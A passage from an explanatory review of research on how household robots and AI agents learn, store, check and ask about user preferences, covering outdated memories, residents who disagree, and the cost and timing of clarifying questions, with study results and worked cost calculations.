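| Learning from each correction (CIPHER) | 44.4% |
| TidyBot's summary of examples | 35.5% |
| No information about the user | 28.0% |

These figures are averages over four language models, and CLIPR's results varied widely between them, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. Its lead over CIPHER is therefore weak evidence that conversation works better than correction.

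The test's user is also unusual. For each kind of object, Hyk and Saisubramanian set the user's preference to the place that survey participants most often accepted, such as a top cabinet for pans. This makes the user's taste as conventional as possible, and a robot with the survey's counts could choose every place correctly without a conversation. Up to four of the eight places had been accepted by other participants, but choosing one of them counted as wrong. Because the user's preferences come from a separate vote on each kind of object, they need not follow from any common reason, and a short list of rules can't capture them well. AmbiK's invented user, by contrast, follows general principles such as preferring ceramic to plastic. A real family is probably somewhere in between, with a few principles and many habits that arose by chance.

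Hyk and Saisubramanian also ran a study with 30 people, who answered up to five questions about their kitchen preferences. CLIPR then chose correctly in 84% of situations like those in the sample tasks. GATE, a method that keeps the transcript of the conversation instead of turning it into rules, chose correctly in 70%. In less familiar situations, CLIPR was correct in 87% and GATE in 85%, a difference that could easily be chance. All but one participant agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately. The preferences included hot or cold drinks and healthy or indulgent snacks, which people can describe more easily than the logic behind how they arrange their cupboards.

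The user can also read written rules, so she can correct one like "everyday glasses go left of the sink" before the robot misplaces anything. In many cases, rules that one language model wrote also worked with another, so a family might not have to start again when the manufacturer updates the robot. However, CLIPR assumes that preferences stay the same, but they often change.

### When the examples fit two rules

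The methods ask for different things from the user and tend to go wrong in different ways:

| Method | What it needs | How it could misplace a glass |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | A survey of other people, plus the user's shelves or about eight answers | It groups her glasses as similar people do, although she has her own reason for separating them |
| Weighted defaults | A statement or confirmation of each preference | It doesn't apply the rule for wine glasses to champagne flutes |
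| TidyBot | About two placements for each cupboard | It writes "cupboards" when she meant a particular one |
| APOLLO | Five earlier arrangements of the room | It leaves out a glass it has seldom seen |
| CLIPR | Up to ten answers, then a response to each choice | It applies her rule to glasses she wasn't thinking of |

The published scores don't show which method is best, because they depend so much on the test. TidyBot's approach scored 91% on its designers' own scenarios, 44% on PARSEC and 35.5% on Housekeep, although the version tested on PARSEC had less to learn from. Observation takes the least effort from the user, but a robot that only watches can't tell the family's habits from its mess. It can learn the difference by talking with the user, if she knows her reasons and can explain them.

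To put an object where the user wants it, a robot needs examples that cover that object. After a year, it may have learned exactly where the glasses go but have no basis for deciding where to put a new fondue set. The prior-knowledge position is therefore too simple if it treats familiarity with the user as a single quantity that grows over time.

The four placements in the TidyBot example fit two rules equally well, one that stemmed glasses go in the top cupboard and one that glasses for guests go there. Even a better language model couldn't tell from these examples which rule is right. Both rules put a sherry glass kept for guests in the top cupboard, but they give different results for a crystal tumbler that the family uses only at Christmas.

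A robot that considered both rules possible could ask only about objects like the tumbler. Fashae and colleagues mention earlier systems that similarly ask the user when her demonstrations are ambiguous. Suppose the robot gives the first rule a probability of 0.7. Putting one crystal tumbler left of the sink has an expected loss of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is less than the loss of 1 from asking a question, so the robot should act. If it will put away a set of six before anyone can correct it, the expected loss is 3.6, so it should ask about the first one.

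## When should a remembered preference be checked before use?

Even a robot that has learned a preference correctly can apply it wrongly later. Suppose a robot has a note from March to pour the user half a glass of juice. If it looks this up in October, it finds a clear answer and has no obvious reason to ask. But the note could mislead it in four ways:

- It was a one-off wish. She had an upset stomach that evening, and the robot stored her request as a standing preference.
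- It has changed. She has taken up running since March and now wants a full glass.
- It holds only under a condition. She wants half a glass with supper but a full one at breakfast.
- It belongs to someone else. Her husband made the request, and the robot applies it to everyone in the house.

The robot should leave one-off wishes out of its memory, replace preferences that have changed, and record who holds each preference and when it applies.

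### Why the robot doesn't notice

Under the prior-knowledge position, a robot asks about a preference only if it has learned nothing about it. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that works almost exactly this way. The agent fetches and places objects for 40 simulated users. When a request is ambiguous, it searches its notes on that user, asks a question if it finds nothing relevant, and stores the answer. The researchers then gave every user new preferences and let the agent learn again.

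The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent got right from memory alone after each learning period. Other versions of the agent learned from corrections or had no memory.

| How the agent learned | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5 | 68.8 |

After the change, the agent that could only ask did worse than the one with no memory. It rarely asked, because its outdated notes seemed to answer the requests. Old notes did less harm in an online-shopping version of the test, where the same agent still beat the one without a memory, by 56.0% to 27.0%. But *TEPA* (2026), a paper on removing outdated memories from language-model agents, reports another test in which an outdated profile was worse than none, even when the newest entry took precedence.

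Corrections solved most of the problem of outdated preferences. If the user corrects the first mistake after each change in preference, the robot makes about one mistake per change, but without corrections, it can repeat the mistake indefinitely. Once the agent could learn from corrections, letting it ask questions as well raised its score after the change by only half a point, which could be chance. The robot therefore seldom needs to check a preference about juice, because the user can easily correct it. Checking matters more when the first mistake would be serious, or when the user might put up with it silently, which the simulated users never did.

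### Preferences with conditions

Patel and Chernova (2024), in *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, interviewed five people aged 65 to 85 about how a robot should help with 74 to 85 chores each. One wanted the robot to water the houseplants on weekdays but only give a reminder at weekends, when that person had time to do it. Other preferences from the interviews were that the robot should never operate the stove, because of the risk of fire, and that it should not put away pots while the user was asleep.

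Listing all these preferences would take an average of 76.5 rules for every 100 situations. The TAACo system uses more general reasons instead. GPT-4 rates how well each part of a chore fits ideas such as "noisy", "fragile" or "mundane". A small model trained for one user then combines the ratings with eight yes-or-no facts about the situation, such as whether it is the weekend and whether the user is asleep. This model chooses whether the robot should do the chore now, do it later, remind the user or leave it alone.

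The model is also trained on the reasons users give. If a user explains that putting away pots is too noisy while she sleeps, the training makes the model give more weight to noise and sleep. It may then also postpone the vacuuming, which she never mentioned.

With 40 examples of feedback from a user, TAACo chose correctly for 71% of other chores. GPT-4 managed about 61% with the same examples, and a system of explicit rules managed 46%. TAACo's accuracy fell to 64% when it wasn't trained on the users' reasons. Many of its errors came from GPT-4's ratings, and correcting those ratings where users had given their own reasons raised accuracy to 89%. In one case, GPT-4 rated a pot as involving an open flame, so TAACo chose not to put the pots away at all instead of waiting until the user woke up.

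TAACo also handled combinations of conditions poorly. One participant was happy for the robot to fold laundry, but not while both of them were in the cramped space around the closet. And the model can't learn a condition that depends on something outside its eight facts, such as who cooked.

In 9% of cases, TAACo would have done a chore that the user wanted it to leave alone. That error rate is far too high for chores that involve the stove. When a user bans something outright, the robot should store the ban as a fixed rule rather than as another example to generalize from.

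The interviewers asked participants whether their answers would change in certain conditions. A robot could do the same when it first stores a preference, for example by asking "Weekends too?" One such question might save many checks later, although people won't think of every condition in advance.

### Keeping one-off wishes out

In *CarryOn*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a robot system that keeps a text file on each user. The planner can add a preference when the user states it, and after each job a second program reviews the conversation for anything the planner missed. Both have instructions to store only what should still be true on later occasions, so they should save "Always cook 2 eggs from now on" but not "no salt this time". When a user called Bob says he takes his charger everywhere and has to leave by five today, the system records only that he takes the charger everywhere.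 It replaces an entry if he later changes the preference and deletes it if he withdraws the preference.

In one test, a robot arm made sandwiches from toast, lettuce and ham. The user described her preferences in one conversation, the researchers restarted the program, and she then asked only for a sandwich. All 24 steps the planner chose were right. After she described a change in her diet in another conversation, 20 of 24 were right. The sandwiches in the paper's examples take three or four steps each, so 24 steps may represent only six to eight sandwiches.

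In a second test, the robot packed items for outings such as a trip to the gym. It got all 16 steps right when the system held only the user's own file of habits, and 16 of 18 right when the system also held a second user's file. CarryOn gives the planner every user's file with each request and instructs it to use only the requester's, so the planner could mix them up. Wang and colleagues don't report whether that caused the two errors.

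The sandwich conversations included unrelated remarks, but there was no separate measure of how often a one-off wish ended up in a user's file. The storage rule works best when the user includes a word such as "today". Without one, "I don't want any meat" could mean tonight or from now on. The robot can ask which she means, or follow the wish tonight without storing it and see whether it comes up again. If the remark might concern an allergy, though, storing it is safer until she clarifies.

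A robot that deletes a withdrawn preference may not recognize it when it reappears. *HabitusMem* (2026), a paper on memory for language-model agents, proposes keeping such preferences but marking them as withdrawn. In one of its cases, three options expressed a withdrawn preference in different words, and the agent needed the old record to recognize and avoid them. Similarly, a robot that had deleted its user's withdrawn preference for oat milk might find an old carton in the fridge and learn the preference again.

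### A change or an exception?

When a user who normally wants half a glass asks for a full one, the robot can't immediately tell whether her preference has changed. Lim, Li and Stein (2026), in *AdaHome*, deal with this problem in a smart-home assistant that turns devices on and off. After an ambiguous command such as "movie night", the assistant proposes some actions, and the user confirms or corrects them. It stores the result and later compares new commands with up to ten similar ones from the past. Each past occasion i has a weight

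wᵢ = Sᵢ³ · e^(−0.1tᵢ)

where Sᵢ measures how similar the two commands are and tᵢ is the number of days that have passed. An occasion loses half its weight in about seven days. If xᵢ is 1 when the device was on and 0 when it was off, the estimated probability that the user wants it on is

P(on) = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Lim and colleagues tested this on 30 invented sequences of eight commands. Some followed a stable routine, some included a temporary deviation, and some switched permanently to a new preference. The comparison method retrieved stored preferences, added them to the language model's prompt and updated them whenever the user's choice changed.

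| Test | AdaHome | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a stable routine | 87.5% | 52.5% |
| Returned to the old preference after a deviation | 80% | 10% |
| Adopted a lasting new preference | 100% | 30% |

AdaHome took slightly longer to adopt a new preference, averaging 2.6 commands compared with 2.0. This seems reasonable, since it does not treat every exception as a change. However, the percentages are consistent with ten sequences of each kind, so 80% may mean only eight successes. The method also handles only on and off, so it would need changes to learn how much juice to pour.

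The fixed rate of forgetting suits daily routines better than weekly ones. Suppose the user leaves the light on for nine film nights in a row, then turns it off for the tenth. If she watches a film every evening, the formula gives an 85% probability that she wants the light on next time. If she watches one every Friday, the probability is just under 50%, because last week's exception slightly outweighs the nine earlier nights combined. A household robot should therefore consider how many occasions have passed as well as how many days.

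A robot can sometimes anticipate a change in preference. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests conversational assistants on events that imply a new preference before the user states it. At home, a new baby would be a good reason to check an old preference about when to vacuum, even if it had been consistent until then.

### When residents disagree

An apparent change in preference may come from two people with different preferences. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Just Automate It*, interviewed 21 Taiwanese families about how they use energy at home. In one family, the husband limits the water heater to 42°C because he thinks it is wasteful to heat water further and then mix it with cold. His wife raises it to 50°C in winter, and he turns it back down. She sometimes discovers this only after undressing, so she now adjusts the heater before each shower.

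A robot that remembered only the latest setting would keep switching between 42°C and 50°C. If it also recorded who chose each setting, it could raise the temperature for her showers and lower it afterwards. That would spare her the cold water, but it wouldn't end the disagreement, because he also objects to the waste.

In another family, one son gets hot easily at night and the other gets cold. Their mother keeps the air conditioning moderate, gives the first a thin blanket and the second a thick one, and turns down the first son's fan once he is asleep. No single stored temperature could represent this arrangement. In a third home, a visiting grandmother who preferred physical switches turned off the air conditioner by hand, and it later failed to start on schedule. A robot could easily mistake her action for the family's preference.

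Many differences between residents need no compromise, since each person can have coffee the way they like it. But residents share one water heater, and glasses are hard to find unless everyone agrees where to keep them. *Dynamic Conflict Resolution of IoT Services in Smart Homes* (2021) lists four ways to choose a television channel when residents disagree: rank people by age or role, follow whoever asked first, choose at random, or tell the residents to settle it themselves.

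Most of these are unsuitable for the glasses. If the robot chose a place at random each evening, everyone would have to search for them. If it followed whoever asked first, it would favor the person who set it up. Among the families Hong and colleagues interviewed, fathers more often configured the technology, while mothers more often adjusted it as circumstances changed. Letting the residents decide fits better with what people already do. In a survey reported in *You, Me, and IoT* (2020), people whose households had disagreed about connected devices most often dealt with the disagreement by discussing appropriate use.

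Discussion may be harder when one person depends on the other. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) proposes that a robot treat each preference as an argument and recalculate its strength as new information arrives. The paper applies this to a caregiver and a care recipient who want different things during a frailty assessment. A single case study can't show whether either person would usually accept the outcome. CarryOn's test doesn't show this either, because its two users had different habits but weren't competing over the same thing.

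Anyone choosing a robot for a shared home should ask the maker whether the robot keeps a separate memory for each person, and whether residents can read, correct and delete what it has stored.

### What the history cannot answer

Sometimes the robot's memory doesn't contain the answer. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether phone agents, which operate apps on a user's behalf, can recognize when this happens. The agents received a record of 3,051 past events from one invented user's life and had to complete 130 tasks. For example, when the user asks for a booking at his usual restaurant, the record shows which restaurant he means but not how many people are coming tomorrow, which the agent can learn only by asking.

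The best agent, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required actions but completed only 47.7% of the tasks entirely as the user wanted. No agent obtained more than 44.3% of the information that only the user could give. Between 23% and 40% of what the agents asked for was unnecessary or repeated.

Ning and colleagues then told two agents to look for anything they couldn't determine from the record and ask about it before starting. *Recall* is the share of the necessary information that an agent obtained by asking, and *precision* is the share of its requests that yielded new and necessary information.

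| Agent | Recall | Precision | Tasks fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.7% | 60.4% | 39.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told to clarify | 85.0% | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21.2% | 70.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, told to clarify | 69.0% | 60.9% | 35.4% |

After this instruction, Sonnet sent about 1.1 more messages per task, or roughly eight more for each additional task it got fully right. The extra messages are worthwhile if a failed task is more than eight times as bad as having to answer a message, which could be true of booking the wrong flight but not of misplacing a glass.

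Giving the agents more of the user's history didn't help them notice what information was missing. Qwen3.8-27B's recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2% as the history grew longer. The agents were also worse than usual at choosing what the user preferred when a new instruction or recent behavior contradicted an old habit. They asked more than twice as many questions when the usual option was unavailable, so they handled an unavailable option better than a remembered preference that might be out of date.

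The percentages probably don't apply to a home. Where possible, the designers chose hidden answers that differed from the app's default, so that guessing would rarely work. In a kitchen, the user may be happy with several results, and the robot can look around for clues, such as the number of plates on the table. But a home has several people and no complete log of what each of them has done.

The tendency to overlook open choices is more likely to carry over to household robots. One agent booked a trip on the dates the app had already filled in, without recognizing that the user might want others. A robot that fills every glass to the same level makes the same kind of mistake, and a year of records about other drinks won't correct it.

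### Five tests before using a memory

To decide whether to check a stored preference, the robot can estimate the probability p that it applies now. The user must have meant it to last, must not have changed her mind since, and must want it in the present situation, and the preference must belong to the person asking. If these four are independent, p is the product of their probabilities. For a user's oat milk, suppose the first three are 0.95 and the last is 0.98:

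p = 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.84

The earlier losses, 1 for a question and 5 for the wrong milk, set the threshold for acting at 0.80, so the robot should pour the oat milk. This estimate is slightly cautious because she may still like a drink made to an outdated preference.

The older the evidence, the more likely it is that she has changed her mind. If preferences of this kind have a 2% chance of changing each month, the probability that hers is unchanged after a year is 0.98¹² ≈ 0.78. That lowers p to about 0.69, so the robot should check. It should measure the age of the evidence from the last time she chose or confirmed oat milk, not from the day it first stored the preference. Preferences change at different rates; a family, for example, may keep its glasses in the same cupboard for a decade.

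The number of consistent observations helps the robot tell a standing preference from a one-off wish. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no prior knowledge, gives a simple estimate. After n matching choices, the probability that the next one will match is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With no other doubts, the robot would need three matching observations to reach the 0.80 threshold for milk and 18 to reach the 0.95 threshold for throwing food away. An explicit "always" should count for much more than one observation, and an evening when the user simply drank the half glass the robot poured should count for less than one.

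The robot needs to store some details of the occasions on which it learned a preference, such as the time, the meal and who was present, so that it can judge whether the current situation matches. If it has seen a preference only at family suppers, it has a reason to check before applying it at a dinner with guests.

Uncertainty about who is asking can outweigh all the other evidence. If the robot is only 60% sure whose voice it heard, p for a personal preference can't exceed 0.60, however often it has served that person. For something shared, such as where the glasses go, recognizing the speaker isn't enough, because the result also affects the other residents.

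The stakes determine how high p must be and whether the robot should follow the preference or check it when unsure. If the robot doubts an old note that the user is vegetarian, it can still make her a sandwich without ham, because little harm follows if the note is out of date. But if a note says she never wants leftover rice, the robot should check before throwing the rice away, since it can't get the rice back if she has changed her mind.

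## What does a question cost the user, and how can it cost less?

A robot should check before it throws out leftover rice, but the person who answers still has to put up with the question. The cost rule reduces this burden to a single number, q. If a user is reading on the sofa when the robot asks where a glass goes, q has up to four parts:

- **Interruption.** She stops reading and later has to find her place again.
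- **Answering.** She listens, remembers the cupboard and describes it.
- **Making up her mind.** If she has never thought about where this glass belongs, she has to form a preference on the spot.
- **Repetition.** If she told the robot yesterday, hearing the question again irritates her.

It helps to separate interruption from irritation because they have different remedies. Asking at a better time interrupts the user less, but the question is just as irritating if she has already answered it.

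### What people report when a robot interrupts them

Answering usually takes little time. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023), 30 students memorized ten words and walked to one of four stations while a robot fetched the pen they would need there. On the way, the robot asked where they were going, and the exchange took about five seconds. At that rate, even the 22 questions per breakfast from the ADAPT planner that asked the most would take less than two minutes.

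The questions didn't noticeably affect the students' memory either, since the students recalled about 75% of the words with or without one. But they rated the robot as significantly less helpful when it asked, often by less than a point on a five-point scale. The researchers had scripted the robot to bring the right pen whatever the student answered, so nobody saw a mistake that a question could have prevented. People at home might mind the questions less if the robot had already put their glasses in the wrong cupboard.

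Students found a question significantly more distracting than no question when it came from five metres away, but not when it came from 1.2 to 4.2 metres away. Mannem and colleagues suggest that a robot should ask while it is close, even if the question may prove unnecessary. This advice seems too strong for a kitchen, where the robot can usually go over to the user once it knows it needs an answer.

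Disabled users may find questions more of a burden than other users do. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) studied this for a robot arm that feeds people and can ask how to pick up an unfamiliar food. In an online study, participants answered questions presented as a robot's every minute or two, often while adding numbers or transcribing a video. The team combined participants' ratings of each question into a workload score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.36 for 89 people without mobility limitations, and 0.40 for 14 people with such limitations and three occupational therapists who simulated them. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the wording of the rating questions may explain some of it, because people without limitations rated only mental demand while the others rated mental or physical demand.

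The feeding robot uses a formula fitted to these ratings to predict the workload of its next question. It asks if

G > w × predicted workload

where G is an optimistic estimate of how well its second-best action would work, minus a pessimistic estimate for its best one. Suppose the pessimistic estimate for the best action is 0.4 and the optimistic estimate for the runner-up is 0.7. Then G is 0.3, and with a weight w of 0.5 and a predicted workload of 0.4, the robot asks, because 0.3 is more than 0.2.

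Nineteen people tried the robot with banana, carrot and cantaloupe. It usually asked about the banana and picked up the other foods without help. Its success rate was 26% higher than that of a robot that never asked, and the change in workload was 47% lower than with one that always asked. The only participant with a mobility limitation, who has multiple sclerosis, reported low workload with every method. Banerjee and colleagues think this may be because the participant often asks for help in daily life.

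Predicting workload from a group's ratings can make the robot serve that group worse. In simulation, when the robot used the formula for people without limitations, it asked about 87% of foods and its average success per attempt was 0.67. When it used the formula for people who had or simulated limitations, it asked about 33% and its success fell to 0.34. When it always asked, its success was 0.73. Someone who can't eat without help might be willing to answer more questions to get a better meal, so she should be able to set w herself.

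We can learn little from these ratings about the effect of repeated questions, because participants spent only five and a half minutes in each condition. Formulas that included up to five minutes of earlier questions predicted workload no better than one that used only the current question and the person's initial workload, but a question asked every evening might take weeks to become irritating.

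### Teaching the robot or waiting for it to ask

If a robot doesn't ask questions, the user has to work out what to tell it. *EgoAsk* tests whether questions can spare her this work. The user wears smart glasses that share her view with the robot. A language model lists personal facts that could affect future chores and removes those the robot has already learned. It then gives each remaining fact two scores from 0 to 2, one for relevance to what she is doing and one for usefulness later. The program asks about the fact with the highest product of the two scores, or asks nothing if every product is zero. If she is drinking from a cup, it might ask, "What do you usually drink from this cup?"

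In the study, 18 people aged 19 to 33 tidied three sets of five objects in a laboratory arranged like a home. In one round, they told the robot whatever they thought it should know. In the other two, the robot asked up to three questions per object, either during the tidying or after it. The order of the rounds varied between participants, who rated the burden of each round on scales from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest).

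| Average rating | User volunteers information | Robot asks during tidying | Robot asks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.09 | 3.01 |
| Working out what the robot still lacked | 4.67 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| Recalling how they had handled an object | 3.94 | 3.56 | 5.33 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 3.20 | 2.28 |

Questions changed the kind of effort people made more than the amount. Overall workload did not differ significantly, but people found it much easier to know what to tell the robot when it asked. One participant didn't realize that the use of a laptop was worth mentioning until the robot asked about it. When the robot asked questions after the tidying, people had to think back to what they had done, and one returned to the table to look at an object before answering.

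There is only weak evidence that questions during the task interrupted people more. The difference across all three rounds could be chance (p = 0.096), although a direct comparison of asking during and after the tidying was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Some of the interruption came from slow software. One participant had moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about the first.

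Even so, 11 of the 18 preferred to be asked during the task, five preferred to be asked afterwards, and two preferred to volunteer information. One explained, "I'd rather be interrupted a few times on the spot than keep worrying afterwards."

*EgoAsk* also cites a 2010 study by Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, in which a robot learned concepts better when it asked questions, but the teaching was not significantly shorter. The researchers in the new study didn't measure how accurate or complete the robot's knowledge was, so we don't know whether it learned more too.

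Participants rated the difficulty of giving accurate information at only 1.6 to 2.4 out of 7. This may underestimate the difficulty at home, because they were pretending the researchers' objects were their own. They had no real habits with those objects, so an answer such as "this mug is for coffee" could not be wrong.

### Telling the user what to attend to

Some questions are hard because the user has to weigh several things at once. If a robot shows her two ways of carrying a mug, one may be steadier, while the other may keep the mug further from her laptop. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot makes such comparisons easier by asking about what her earlier teaching left unclear and telling her which feature to consider when she answers.

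In simulation, a robot arm carried either a utensil near a stove or a mug near a laptop, and a simulated user chose between pairs of movements. The researchers then measured how well the robot's preferred movements matched the user's true wishes. Averaged over 20 combinations of missing information, targeted questions did 13.0% better than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions.

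Explanations sometimes hurt performance in the simulations. If the user thinks only about her laptop when she answers, the robot learns that distance from the laptop matters but not how to balance that distance against keeping the mug upright. When her teaching had left only one feature unresolved, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined.

Twelve people also answered questions with targeting, with explanations, with both, and with neither. In each case, they answered ten questions for each of two tasks. Targeting and explanations each helped the robot learn significantly more, and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload. Targeting had no effect on workload, so it benefits the user by reducing the number of answers the robot needs. Participants' rankings of the four combinations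 showed no significant preference, and some participants disliked concentrating on a single feature.

The researchers compared the explained questions with data from 12 other people who had corrected a robot by physically moving its arm. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for moving the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 for the questions and 24.2 for moving the arm, but that difference could be due to chance.

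However, the participants didn't have to decide what they wanted, because the researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table and away from the laptop and the person. The study therefore shows that explanations help people express a preference they already have. Someone who has never thought about which shelf her glasses go on might find an explanation helpful too, but she might also start to think the shelf matters because the robot mentioned it.

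### Four ways to ask about the glasses

The form of a question affects how much work the user has to do:

| Form | Example | What she has to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "Where do the glasses go?" | Remember a place and describe it | She says "in the cupboard" and there are five |
| Choice of two | "Top shelf or left of the sink?" | Pick one | She wants neither |
| Confirmation of a default | "Top shelf, as usual?" | Say yes or no | She says yes without thinking |
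| Standing preference | "Should the everyday glasses always go left of the sink?" | Think about later occasions | She forgets an exception |

In the pen-fetching experiment, "What station are you going to?" was significantly more distracting than no question, while the two kinds of yes-or-no question were not. This suggests that open questions are more of a burden, but Mannem and colleagues don't report a direct comparison between the question forms. Their open question was also unusually hard. The students had to name a sequence of three shapes while keeping ten words in mind, which is harder for most people than naming a cupboard.

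Which form is best for a single evening depends on what the robot already knows. Suppose an open question costs 1, a choice of two costs 0.7 and a confirmation costs 0.5. If the robot's suggestions are wrong, it has to ask the open question as well. With p₁ as the probability of its best guess and p₂ as that of its second-best, the expected costs are

confirmation: 0.5 + (1 − p₁)

choice of two: 0.7 + (1 − p₁ − p₂)

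Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that the glasses go on the top shelf and a 10% chance that they go left of the sink. Asking the user to confirm the top shelf then costs 0.7, offering both places as a choice costs 0.8, and an open question costs 1. At 45% and 35%, the choice is best at 0.9, because confirmation costs 1.05. At 30% and 20%, confirmation and the choice both cost 1.2, so the robot should simply ask where the glasses go. In practice, suggestions cost somewhat less than these figures, because people often answer "No, left of the sink" and the robot doesn't need to ask a second question.

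A confirmation also makes it easy for the user to agree out of habit, for the same reasons that people keep defaults they mildly dislike. That is acceptable when the question is about a glass, but for the rice, "Keep it or throw it out?" is safer than "Throw it out, as usual?" because the user can't answer it with an absent-minded yes.

Whatever the form, the robot should accept "I don't mind" as an answer, so that a user who has no preference needn't invent one.

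### Asking once for many evenings

A question about a standing preference takes more thought, so suppose it costs 3. Without the answer, the robot would have to guess each evening, with an expected cost of 1. This is what guessing costs if the robot is 50% sure of the cupboard and a misplaced glass has a loss of 2. After n evenings, the net saving is

n × 1 − 3

After three evenings, the question has saved the user as much trouble as it caused, and after four it has saved more. For a guest staying two nights, it isn't worth asking.

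The saving depends on the robot storing the answer and on the answer staying true. Suppose the answer has a probability s of still holding from one occasion to the next, and saves nothing once it lapses. The total expected saving is then

1 + s + s² + s³ + …

If s is 0.9, the total saving still passes 3 on the fourth occasion (3.44). If s is 0.7, it passes 3 on the seventh. If s is two-thirds or less, it never does. A question about the cupboard is therefore worth asking, but one about how much juice she wants may not be.

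A robot that would learn the right cupboard from one correction should still guess first, because the total expected cost of guessing is then only 1.

### Before, during or after the chore

A robot can interrupt the user less often by asking several questions at once. If each interruption costs the user 0.6 units and each answer costs 0.4, three separate questions cost 3 units, while three asked together cost 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.8.

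If the robot asks early, it may ask about choices that never arise. The user might think carefully about what to do with leftovers and then find that her family has finished the rice. If each of the three choices has a probability a of arising, asking about each one only when it arises costs 3a on average. Asking all three questions together at the start is better only if a is above 0.6. But if she has just given the command, her attention is already on the robot and the interruption costs almost nothing. The three questions then cost 1.2, and asking them at once is better if a is above 0.4.

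The robot can avoid many questions by looking at the table first. *LHAW* (2026), a study of software agents on long tasks, counts it as a timing error if an agent asks three or more questions at the start, before exploring. It also counts asking too late as an error.

For some questions, the robot can keep working while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models software agents that submit a question, carry on with whatever doesn't depend on the answer, and withdraw the question if they find the answer themselves. A household robot could send "Keep the rice?" to the user's phone while it loads the dishwasher, and delete the message if somebody eats the rice. The user can reply when it suits her, but the robot needs a safe default in case she doesn't look at the message.

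How long a question can wait depends on what it is about. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), information about the goal helped software agents only during roughly the first 10% of the work, while information about inputs helped until about halfway through. In 300 sessions where the agents chose when to ask, they asked about goals far too late. The percentages may not apply to housework, but the distinction probably does. The robot should ask whether "clear the table" includes the half-finished jigsaw before it starts, but it can wait to ask where the salad bowl goes until it picks it up.

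Mannem and colleagues found no significant difference between asking at the beginning of the task and asking in the middle. But the task was only a short walk across a room, so a late answer had little work to disrupt.

Asking afterwards suits people who want to finish what they are doing, provided they can remember what the question is about. *EgoAsk* proposes saving, with the user's permission, where the object was and what she did with it, and showing her this when the robot asks later. One participant wanted to pause the questions when busy. Another wanted immediate questions only about objects whose place varies, since those with a fixed place are easy to remember.

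### "Don't ask me first"

A user who tells the robot, "Don't ask me first, just put the glasses away," has a standing preference not to be asked. If the robot forgets it, she has to answer a question and explain again that she didn't want one.

In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether software agents that handle messages, schedules and files can learn preferences like this. The agents dealt with four users, simulated by language models and based on television characters, in 99 sessions over four months. The users had preferences about things like how much the agent did without asking and how it requested missing information, and these could differ between work and personal life. They never stated these preferences outright, so the agent had to infer them from the users' reactions.

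Without memory, the agents chose the right behavior 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choice. Three memory systems that searched for relevant entries did no better, at about 50%. A simpler system, which gave the agent its whole file of notes each time, reached 59.2%.

The search systems looked for entries that resembled the user's current message, so they tended to return earlier tasks instead of complaints about how the agent had behaved. In a sample of decisions, they gave the agent a relevant preference in 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the file. A household robot that searched its notes for "glasses" could miss a remark such as "Stop asking me things during supper." It would do better to keep these preferences in a short list and read the whole list before every question.

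The notes file also led agents to apply preferences too widely. When a user wanted different behavior at work and in personal life, agents with the file got both right in 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory. A household robot would make the same kind of mistake if it took "don't ask" about the glasses as permission to throw out food. Li and colleagues used simulated users, so they didn't measure how much repeated questions bother people, but designers can test whether a robot makes the same mistakes as the agents.

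When a user says "don't ask me first" without saying what that covers, the robot can reasonably apply the cost rule and treat the instruction as a higher cost for questions rather than as a ban on them. If q rises from 1 to 5, the robot will never ask which cupboard a glass belongs in, but it still shouldn't throw out the rice when it is only 70% sure that nobody wants it. It can respect the user's wish by putting the rice in the fridge without asking.
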